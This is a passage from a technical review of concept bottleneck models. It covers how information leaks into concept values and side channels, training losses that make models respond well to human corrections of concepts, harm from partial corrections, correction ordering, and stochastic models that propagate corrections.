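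The proposed definition splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, the part that an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

R stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the residuals to contain all the information about the task label that the input adds to the true concepts. Under localisation, the correctable part of a concept should add as much information about the task label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

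The ordinary CBM in the running example fails the sufficiency condition because the input adds 1 bit of information about the label and the model has no residual to hold it. The hybrid model with the label in its side channel meets both conditions, since the side channel holds the full bit and the true concepts add no further information.

Localisation fails if the side channel duplicates a concept. Suppose the label always equals the second concept, and the side channel also encodes that concept. The true second concept adds 1 bit of information about the label beyond the first concept, but the model's value for the second concept adds none beyond the side channel. The label predictor can then ignore that value, and correcting it may have no effect.

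A model that works perfectly can also fail the localisation formula. Suppose the label is 1 if a concept matches an unlabelled feature of the image, and the two are independent fair coin tosses. An ideal hybrid model stores the concept in its concept value and the feature in its side channel. The true concept alone carries 0 bits about the label, but the concept value adds 1 bit once the side channel is known. The two sides of the formula therefore differ by one bit, although the model is accurate and every correction works. Taken literally, localisation is not a necessary condition for an accurate model that people can correct, contrary to Espinosa Zarlenga's claim.

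The conditions do not guarantee useful corrections either, because they describe the representation but not the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that hybrid models can separate concepts cleanly from other information and still respond poorly to interventions after ordinary joint training. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that corrections can do harm even if a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

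### Adding the intervention test to the loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss under full intervention to the training objective:

L_int = average of task loss(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation of input x after every concept is set to its true value. The full objective is the usual joint loss plus λ_int × L_int, where λ_int weights the new term.

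With the best possible label predictor, L_int equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower L_int only by putting more information about the label into the residuals. This is the sufficiency condition. In the running example, H(Y | C) is 1 bit. The hybrid model can reduce L_int to 0 by encoding the label in its side channel. An ordinary CBM has no residual, so its L_int can't fall below 1 bit, and this L_int is the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor.

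The proof assumes that an intervention replaces exactly the concept part of the representation, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction. The second assumption may not hold in the experiments, most of which use linear label predictors.

L_int does not directly require localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several are available. During training interventions, the true concept is already in a known place, so reading it there should be easier than encoding it again in the side channel and learning to find it. This hypothesis has some experimental support.

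### A hybrid model with 500 extra units

The main experiment used an incomplete version of CUB with 22 concepts, drawn from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. Joint logit models, large hybrid models and CEMs without RandInt did not improve under intervention on this version. With the full set of 112 concepts, they all improved, though CEMs without RandInt improved only slightly. The incomplete concept set therefore seems to be why leakage so badly damaged their response to intervention.

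Adding L_int made the large hybrid model and the CEM highly responsive. The hybrid model had 500 side-channel units, far more than its 22 concept values, so it had ample room for leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained model without a side channel:

| Model | Task accuracy | Mean concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.61% | 93.90% |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% |

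Before any correction, the hybrid model was 26 points more accurate than the independent model, although their concept predictions were about equally good. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct. The hybrid model must therefore have been using information from outside the concepts, but the corrections still helped.

Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two models use their concepts in the same way by comparing their linear label predictors, which give every input a weight for each species. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the hybrid model shared an average of 4.31 with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid model without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Results were similar for other numbers of top weights.

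L_int thus changed which inputs received the largest weights, but these weights do not show how much the side channel contributes. Suppose the five largest concept weights for a species are each 2 and those concepts are all present, so they add 10 to its score. If each of the 500 side-channel units has a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1, together they add 25, but none of them would appear in the top five. The 26-point gain in accuracy also suggests that the side channel decides many predictions.

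L_int also helped on other datasets, with some qualifications. On the reduced version of AwA2, jointly trained models with ordinary soft concepts were more accurate than independent models before any corrections, but lost accuracy once corrections began because these overwrote the leaked information. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, side channels could easily memorise the training images. To counter this, Espinosa Zarlenga tested a version that randomly dropped 75% of the side-channel units during training.

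### What a passed test means after training for it

L_int applies the full intervention test to the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose λ_int from 0, 1, 5 and 10 by the area under the intervention curve on validation images. A good curve on new images still shows that the model has learned to use corrections, which is useful to anyone who wants to make them. But it is weaker evidence that the model predicts the label from the concepts for the right reasons, because training rewards any method that does well under intervention.

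For example, one of the paper's own experiments trained a network with L_int but without any concept loss, using the incomplete version of CUB. It treated 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer as concept values, and the interventions during training replaced their outputs with true concept labels. The layer's other neurons still passed information to the final prediction. After training, the network became more accurate as more of the 22 neurons were given true values.

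The neurons also represented the concepts to some extent, with a mean concept AUC of 80.79%. This supports the simplicity hypothesis, because no loss rewarded the neurons' outputs for matching the concepts. The network did receive concept labels through L_int, however, and its label predictor learned to use them, so a neuron's output is more useful for predicting the species if it resembles the concept that sometimes replaces it.

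For someone who wants to read the concepts, however, an AUC of 81% is much worse than the 94% of the models trained with a concept loss. The network improves when given the true values, but its own values are a poor guide to what is in the photograph. Concept accuracy therefore needs a separate test, because a model with a good intervention curve can still display inaccurate concepts.

A model can have a low L_int even if its label predictor ignores the concepts. In the running example, the hybrid model gets the label from its side channel and has an L_int of 0, but correcting a concept never changes its prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model became more accurate with corrections, so it did use its concepts. The running example shows why a tester should look at the whole curve and not only at its high end point.

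### Do the displayed concepts explain the prediction?

How well a model responds to corrections doesn't show whether its displayed concepts explain its predictions. The earlier model that ignored its unreliable concept A predicts the label entirely from concept B. If its concept values are binary, a person can trace every prediction to them, but correcting A doesn't change its predictions. A hybrid model, by contrast, can respond well to every correction even though its side channel determines most of its predictions.

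Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish two requirements for interpretability. Functional interpretability means a person can follow how the label predictor combines its inputs, as with a linear layer. Representation interpretability means the inputs have a known meaning. If a single side-channel unit encodes the label and a linear layer copies it, the calculation is easy to follow but explains nothing about the image.

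A readable label predictor can make a hybrid model rely more on its side channel. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but no linear predictor can calculate it from them. A hybrid model with a linear predictor therefore needs its side channel to be accurate, while one with a more flexible predictor could be accurate without it.

To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra replace the side channel's value for each image with its distribution over the whole training set, so that it contains no information about that image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the model's predicted label stays the same. With 1,000 test images, their formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The paper's example gives 2 points, which is too small.

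Without its side channel, the hybrid model in the running example has no information about the label, so it predicts the same label for every image. This matches its normal predictions half the time, so its SIS is 50%. A model that depends completely on its side channel can therefore score well above 0, especially when there are few classes.

SIS addresses the question left open by the comparison of weights on CUB. If the hybrid model without its side channel were about as accurate as the independent model, removing the side channel would change at least 26% of its predictions. Debot and Marra also note that making a model use its concepts more is a weaker aim than making it depend less on its side channel, because a model can use both heavily. In their experiments, models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels. Penalizing this dependence reduced it and improved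 the response to interventions.

Espinosa Zarlenga responds to such concerns by arguing that partial explanations are still useful, and that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested until someone defines interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete concept set can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. This last argument is mistaken because explaining a prediction is different from explaining the true label. An incomplete concept set can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but it can explain the prediction of a model that uses nothing else. If such a model confuses two species because no concept separates them, a reader can see this from the displayed concepts.

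### The case for keeping hidden reasons out

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of why this difference matters. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy and displays concepts such as tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts do not record. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a clinician can't check the actual reason for the recommendation. Correcting the grade may also change the recommendation in a way unrelated to the grade.

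Benign leakage would solve only the second problem. If the concept were well localised, correcting the grade would leave the signs of spread in the side channel, and the recommendation could improve. But the clinician still could not see that the model had found those signs or tell whether it was wrong about them. A model restricted to its named concepts would be less accurate, but the clinician would know that it had not considered spread and could take that into account.

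The better model depends on how people will use it. If they mainly want accurate predictions and a chance to add what they know, Espinosa Zarlenga's case for the leaky model is strong. If they must check the reasons behind a decision, improvement under intervention doesn't meet their need. Parisini and colleagues accept that side channels are one response to missing concepts, but warn that a model may rely on them so much that it becomes equivalent to a network without concepts.

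### Restricting each value to its concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Antonio Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training requires each value to contain its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else. Even a value that encoded the entire image could satisfy the concept loss. Their minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the value Zⱼ contains about the input X beyond the true concept Cⱼ.

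For binary concepts, the penalty is half the squared distance between the encoder's output and its target, multiplied by a weight γ. The target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The running example shows why this discourages a code. As logits, the values 0.01 and 0.09 are about −4.6 and −2.3. Their penalties at γ = 1 are 1.27 and 0.24, an average of 0.75, and the values for a present concept give the same average. Encoding the label can reduce the task loss by at most 0.69, so the code adds more loss than it removes. With the ordinary concept loss, the same code added only 0.052. The noise also makes the two values harder to tell apart.

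To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some features from the concept labels. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those features the learned values removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. On Shapes3D, whose pictures also underlie 3dshapes, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the withheld features in the table are the colours of the floor and wall. On CUB, the withheld features were the attributes from 15 of the 27 groups used.

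| Model | Shapes3D: uncertainty removed | Shapes3D: task accuracy | CUB: uncertainty removed | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 15.8% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

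On Shapes3D, the penalty removed almost all information about the colours. Task accuracy fell to about 30% with medium and high γ, roughly the same as for models that pass on only binary concepts. Almudévar and colleagues count this fall as a success, because the concepts contain little information about the shape and the other models could only have identified it through leakage.

The MCBM with low γ shows that a leakage measure based on withheld features can miss leaked information about the label. The model removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the colours but still identified every shape, so it must have leaked the shape itself.

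The results on photographs are less clear. The differences on CUB are about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images, even a high γ reduced the measure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. One likely reason is that the encoders got about 15% of CIFAR-10's concept values wrong. Such errors can carry information about other features, and a penalty can't remove them if the encoder can't recognise the concept.

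Ordinary CBMs also leaked information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their concept values reduced uncertainty about the viewing orientation by 20.6%, and a CEM's reduced it by 40.9%. With the penalty, the reduction was 0.0% at every strength tested.

The penalty reduced concept accuracy only slightly on CUB, from 96.3% in the ordinary CBM to 95.8% with high γ. It also improved responses to interventions on CIFAR-10 and CUB, where ordinary CBMs could become less accurate after several interventions and MCBMs with low or medium γ responded best. On AwA2, where every model had retained little extra information, the models responded almost identically.

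For incomplete concept sets, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an unlabelled value to hold the missing information, so that the named values can represent only their concepts. This would be a hybrid model much like the one Espinosa Zarlenga defends, but with an explicit penalty to keep other information out of the concept values. The penalty would not limit how much the label predictor relies on the unlabelled value, so a clinician reading the concepts could still miss the main reason for a prediction.

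## Correcting only some of the concepts

A clinician who disagrees with one displayed concept will probably correct only that one. A model can respond badly to this partial intervention even if correcting every concept improves its predictions. Each of the k concepts can be corrected or left alone, which gives 2ᵏ combinations, and a full intervention tests only one of them. That is about 4 million combinations for 22 concepts and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 concepts of CUB.

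Partial corrections also mix true concept values with predicted ones, and the label predictor may not have seen such combinations in training.

### Measuring harm along a path

Verghese and colleagues measure harm as the rise in average task loss after an intervention on any subset of the concepts. When the subset contains all the concepts, this measure gives the harm after full correction.

To study partial correction, the tester corrects the concepts one at a time in many different orders. Each order is a path from the uncorrected state to the fully corrected one. Maximum partial harm is the largest harm at any point between the two ends. A path is harmful if the average loss at any of these points is higher than the uncorrected model's. A correction that undoes only part of an earlier gain doesn't make a path harmful.

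In the running example, with the error rate as the loss, correcting the first concept raises the error from 0% to 50%, and correcting the second changes nothing. Harm after full correction and maximum partial harm are both 50 percentage points. One of the two possible orders starts with the first concept, so half the paths are harmful. Unlike a full intervention, the partial corrections also show which concept value contained the code.

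### Harm without leakage

Correcting only some of the concepts can make a correct prediction wrong, even if nothing has leaked. Suppose the label is the number of black parts on a bird, counting only the wings and the tail. For a bird with pale wings and a black tail, the true concepts (wings, tail) are (0, 1). The encoder confuses the two parts and outputs (1, 0), which still gives the correct total of 1. Correcting only the wings gives (0, 0) and an incorrect total of 0. Correcting the tail as well restores the total to 1.

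Correcting only one concept can also lower accuracy on average. Suppose 80% of birds have exactly one black part, with the wings black in half of them and the tail in the other half, while 10% have both parts black and 10% have neither. In a random tenth of the birds with one black part, the encoder mistakes which part is black, and it makes no other mistakes. Accuracy is 100% before any correction, 92% after correcting either concept alone, and 100% after correcting both. Neither of the encoder's concept values contains more information about the label, or about the other concept, than the true value does.

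| Model | Harm after full correction | Maximum partial harm | Harmful paths | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50 points | 50 points | 50% | Yes |
| Counting black parts | 0 | 8 points | 100% | No |

The clean model has the larger share of harmful paths, so this share can't measure leakage. Correcting one concept does harm here because the encoder's two mistakes cancel each other out. If the mistakes were independent, correcting one would help on average, although it could still worsen the prediction for a particular bird.

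### Why benign leakage does not prevent harm

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if a model almost perfectly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. In their proof, localisation is exact (each concept's own information stays in its own value) and sufficiency is nearly exact (the side channel holds the label information that the concepts lack).

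The proof uses a model with one named concept C and one unlabelled feature U, which are independent fair coin tosses. The numeric label is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder predicts C wrongly with a small probability p. The side channel is 1 if the predicted concept differs from U, and 0 if they match. The label predictor can always work out U from the predicted concept and the side channel, and it outputs the predicted concept plus b times U.

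Let b be 10, and take an input with C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct label is 1:

1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept. This matches U, so the side channel is 0.
2. The label predictor receives two zeros, concludes that U is 0 and outputs 0. This is off by 1.
3. Someone corrects the concept to 1, while the side channel stays at 0.
4. The label predictor takes the 0 to mean that U matches the corrected concept. It concludes that U is 1 and outputs 11, which is off by 10.

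The average squared error over all inputs rises from p to b²p. With p = 0.01 and b = 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1. A smaller p brings the model closer to exact sufficiency, but a large enough b still keeps the increase in error above any chosen limit.

The harm can be arbitrarily large only in absolute terms. The correction makes existing errors b times as large but doesn't add new ones, because the predicted label was already wrong for every input with a wrong concept. The label's range also grows with b. Its variance is (b² + 1)/4, so the harm is always less than 4p times the variance, and relative to the variance it vanishes as sufficiency becomes exact.

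The example also has only one concept, so correcting it is a full intervention, and L_int, the task loss with every concept corrected, would penalise the resulting harm. The theorem shows that even the best possible label predictor for the model's own outputs can misread the side channel after a correction. Partial corrections can cause the same problem, since they also change a concept value and leave the side channel unchanged.

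### What training on full corrections leaves out

L_int trains a model on the fully corrected state and puts no direct constraint on other states. To see how much this matters, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on CUB, using the per-image attribute labels. The models took CLIP image features as input and had 50 concept values and 32 side-channel units. For each of 80 sets of 50 concepts, they trained one model without an intervention loss, one with L_int, and one with L_int plus a new loss described below. They then corrected the concepts of every model in the same 512 random orders.

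L_int reduced the mean harm after full correction from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all the concepts now helped slightly. But 91.2% of the paths still contained a harmful state, and the maximum harm from partial correction averaged 0.0054.

The share of harmful paths is high partly because the threshold is low. A path counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any of the 49 points between its ends. Even the maximum rise of 0.0054 is small, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct species by 0.995 for every bird. But the 512 orders pass through at most 25,088 of about 10¹⁵ intermediate states, so the true maximum could be higher. The losses are also averaged over all the test birds, and a small average change can result from large changes in opposite directions.

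Some of the harm may come from the noisy per-image labels, because a "correction" sometimes replaces a sensible prediction with an annotator's mistake.

### The monotonic loss

The new loss penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, task loss after the next correction − task loss before it).

There are too many possible corrections to check them all, so each training step samples only a few. For each sample, the method puts the concepts in random order, corrects a randomly chosen number of them, and then corrects one more. In the researchers' synthetic experiments, sampling five corrections per step gave most of the benefit.

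L_mono applies to each image separately, so an improvement on one bird can't offset harm to another. It doesn't adjust the encoder through the concept values, because training could then reduce the penalty by distorting the concept predictions. When the researchers removed this restriction in the synthetic experiments, concept error rose. The loss therefore works mainly by changing the side channel and the label predictor.

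| Measure on CUB | With L_int | With L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful paths | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

Adding L_mono lowered species accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but both models were still slightly more accurate than the one trained without intervention losses (77.94%). Their concept predictions were worse, however. Concept error was 0.1410 without intervention losses, about 10% higher with L_int alone, and about 4% higher with both losses.

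The synthetic experiments used five labelled concepts, so Verghese and colleagues could check all 32 states and all 120 correction orders for each of 10,500 models. In models trained with neither the L_int nor the L_mono loss, 84% of paths were harmful. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced maximum partial harm by up to 99.7%, but L_mono alone reduced harm after full correction less than L_int did.

Harm also increased as the concepts explained less of the label. On CUB, the researchers measured this by training a linear classifier to predict the species from the true concepts and dividing its loss by that of a classifier that uses only how common each species is. This ratio ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the best set of concepts left most of the uncertainty about the species unexplained. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations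 in harm after full correction, 0.08 in maximum partial harm and 0.19 in the share of harmful paths. These associations are modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. In the synthetic data, giving the unlabelled concepts more influence on the label increased harm after full correction and the share of harmful paths, but not maximum partial harm.

Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that L_mono samples the concepts in random order, while people may follow a particular strategy. Some of the sampled states are implausible, such as a bird with a corrected yellow breast and an uncorrected grey belly, and sampling every order with equal probability may miss states that matter in practice.

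### Harmless or merely unresponsive

Corrections never change the predictions of a model that ignores its concepts, so such a model has no intervention harm and an L_mono of 0. In the example with black wings and tails, the label predictor receives (0, 0) both for a half-corrected bird with one black part and for a bird with none, so no rule based on the concepts alone can label both correctly. A hybrid model could store the count in its side channel and ignore the concepts, in which case corrections would not reduce its accuracy or improve it.

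Low harm therefore has to come with evidence that corrections help. On CUB, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss of the models trained with L_int by only 0.0019, whereas L_int had made Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model with 22 concepts much more responsive to corrections. One likely reason for the difference is that this experiment used per-image concept labels, which reveal much less about the species than majority votes do.

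Skirzyński and colleagues tested decision support on a task that involved identifying a robot's type. The probabilistic model ProbCBM predicted the more common type for every robot, and corrections rarely changed its predictions. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and it learns these vectors only by detecting the concept in images. Its detector did no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determined the label, so the two vectors for each of those two concepts were almost identical. Such a model would look safe by any measure of harm, but an expert couldn't use it to catch the rare cases.

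### Which concept to correct first

The order of corrections determines which of the 2ᵏ states a model passes through. Shin and colleagues tested random order and order of uncertainty, which starts with the concepts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. They also tested methods that use the label predictor. One of these chooses the concept whose correction is expected to change the predicted label probabilities the most, averaging the change over the concept's two possible values, weighted by the encoder's probability for each.

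On CUB, correcting concepts in order of uncertainty took far fewer corrections than correcting them in random order. On the skin images of SkinCon, choosing concepts by the expected change in the label probabilities worked best among the practical methods, but its lead over random order was smaller.

No order of correcting concepts was best in every setting. One method chooses the concept whose correction should make the label prediction most certain. With sequential or joint training on CUB, it did worse than random choice. On synthetic data, it was worse than random when each class had distinct concepts, but the best of the practical methods when classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts.

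Correcting the largest concept errors first usually gave the best results. This order is impossible in practice because the tester would have to know the true values in advance, but it shows how much room for improvement remains. It isn't always best for sequential and joint models, because their label predictors weren't trained on true concept values and correcting the worst error may give them a less familiar input.

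Shin and colleagues also found that correcting whole groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours, was generally less effective than correcting the same number of concepts from different groups, because attributes in one group carry overlapping information. With a fixed number of corrections for a batch of images, making more of them on the difficult images worked better than making the same number on every image.

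With the per-image CUB labels, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not reduce the species error at all. Correcting the largest concept errors first reduced it initially, but the error began to rise again after about ten corrections. A tester would miss this reversal by stopping after ten corrections or by measuring the error only after correcting every concept.

Leakage can also make a correction order that works well on clean models worse than a random order. In the running example, the leaky first concept has values between 0.01 and 0.99, while the second concept's values are exactly 0 or 1. Correcting the most uncertain concept first therefore always starts with the leaky one, and accuracy immediately drops to 50%. A random order starts with it only half the time. Making the harmful correction first is useful for testing but bad for users.

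How much further corrections help also depends on who makes them. In Skirzyński and colleagues' decision-support test, an ordinary CBM identified 83.9% of the robots without help:

| Source of corrections | At most one | At most three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expert | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

The first correction provided most of the gain when corrections were perfect, but allowing experts to make three corrections instead of one brought no improvement. Tests that use true labels therefore show the best case.

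### Passing a correction on to related concepts

Correcting one concept can be harmful when it leaves related concepts wrong. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model predicted incorrectly. When a user corrects the main colour to yellow, a yellow crown should also become more likely, but an ordinary CBM changes only the value the user corrected.

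Their stochastic CBM predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits. It consists of a mean for each concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the concepts vary together. When a user corrects some concepts, the model updates the means of the others:

new mean = old mean + Σ_rs Σ_ss⁻¹ × (corrected logits − their old means).

Here Σ_ss contains the variances and covariances of the corrected concepts, and Σ_rs contains their covariances with the remaining ones. Suppose the logit for "mainly yellow" has a mean of −1 and a variance of 4, and its covariance with the logit for "yellow crown" is 3. If the correction raises the first logit to 3, a shift of 4, the second rises by 3/4 × 4 = 3. If the second logit started at −0.5, it ends at 2.5, which raises the probability of a yellow crown from about 38% to 92%.

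This could repair the example with black wings and tails. If the model has learned that the two concepts usually exclude each other, correcting the wings to "not black" makes a black tail more likely. If the covariance is strong enough, the values become (0, 1) and the total stays at 1.

When a concept is corrected to "present", its logit is usually set to the 95th percentile of the training logits. If the model's own logit is already higher than that, the "correction" lowers it, and the update then makes related concepts less likely when it should make them more likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by requiring the logit to move in the direction of the correction. They also keep it within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction, so that one correction does not outweigh everything the model predicted from the image.

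The label predictor in a stochastic CBM receives sampled zeros and ones, as in the hard models of Havasi and colleagues, which limits leakage through the concept values. Before any correction, stochastic CBMs were about as accurate as the other models. On CUB, the version with a separate covariance matrix for each image identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a hard CBM and 69.2% for an autoregressive one. With corrections, especially the first few, the concept and task accuracy of stochastic CBMs rose faster than that of the other models. The autoregressive model caught up only when nearly all the concepts were correct, and it took 15 times as long to make predictions.

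The comparison with concept embedding models (CEMs) is less informative because Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained them without the random interventions that CEMs normally rely on. They did this so that none of the models they compared would be trained with interventions.

Better concept predictions did not always improve the class prediction. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday images for which CLIP supplied the concept labels, correcting concepts in random order at first raised concept accuracy without a matching gain in task accuracy. The researchers attribute this to noise in CLIP's labels. Passing a correction on to other concepts can also spread a user's mistake to concepts that the model had right. The researchers leave the handling of uncertain users to future work.

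*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another approach, which adds a neural network that learns to update all the concepts after one of them is corrected.

### Updating the side channel as well

A stochastic CBM has no side channel, so it loses accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. An ordinary hybrid model has a side channel but leaves it unchanged when a concept is corrected, which caused the harm in Verghese and colleagues' proof. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. Its model predicts one joint normal distribution over the concepts and the side-channel values, so correcting a concept can also change the side channel.

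In principle, this could repair the model in the proof. In that model, the side channel should move in the same direction as the concept if U is 0 and in the opposite direction if U is 1. A single covariance matrix for the whole dataset couldn't represent both cases, but the new model predicts a separate matrix for each input.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on the reduced versions of CUB and AwA2, with 20 side-channel values. The table shows task accuracy before any correction:

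| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM with L_int | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The side channel makes the model about 19 points more accurate than the stochastic CBM on CUB and 23 points more accurate on AwA2. On AwA2, the new model is also more accurate than a linear classifier that receives the true concepts, so it must use information beyond those concepts. Its concept predictions are about as good as those of the other models.

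Corrections still help the model trained with L_int, which exceeds 90% accuracy on the reduced version of CUB once all 22 concepts are correct. That is close to the CEM's accuracy, and the model is ahead of the CEM when only a few concepts are correct, which is more likely in practice. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the side channel to 500 values, corrections hardly changed the accuracy unless the model was trained with L_int, in which case it responded about as strongly as it had with 20 values.

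It is unclear how much of this is due to updating the side channel, because the experiments do not include a version that passes corrections on to other concepts but leaves the side channel unchanged. Marcou and colleagues also point out that concepts and side-channel values can vary together across images but have little covariance within the distribution for a single image. In that case, a correction barely changes the side channel.

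On both versions of AwA2, the first few corrections slightly reduced the model's concept AUC before it recovered. The replacement rule may have caused this, since Marcou and colleagues returned to replacing concept values with the 5th and 95th percentiles. If a concept is present in a tenth of the images and the encoder ranks them correctly, about half of the images with the concept already lie above the 95th percentile. Correcting the concept in those images lowers its value, which shifts related concepts in the wrong direction.

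The intervention curves average over random orders, so they can't show how many individual paths are harmful. L_int covers only the fully corrected state here too, and Marcou and colleagues did not train with L_mono. Updating the side channel may reduce the harm from correcting only some concepts, but testing this would require following individual paths, as Verghese and colleagues did.
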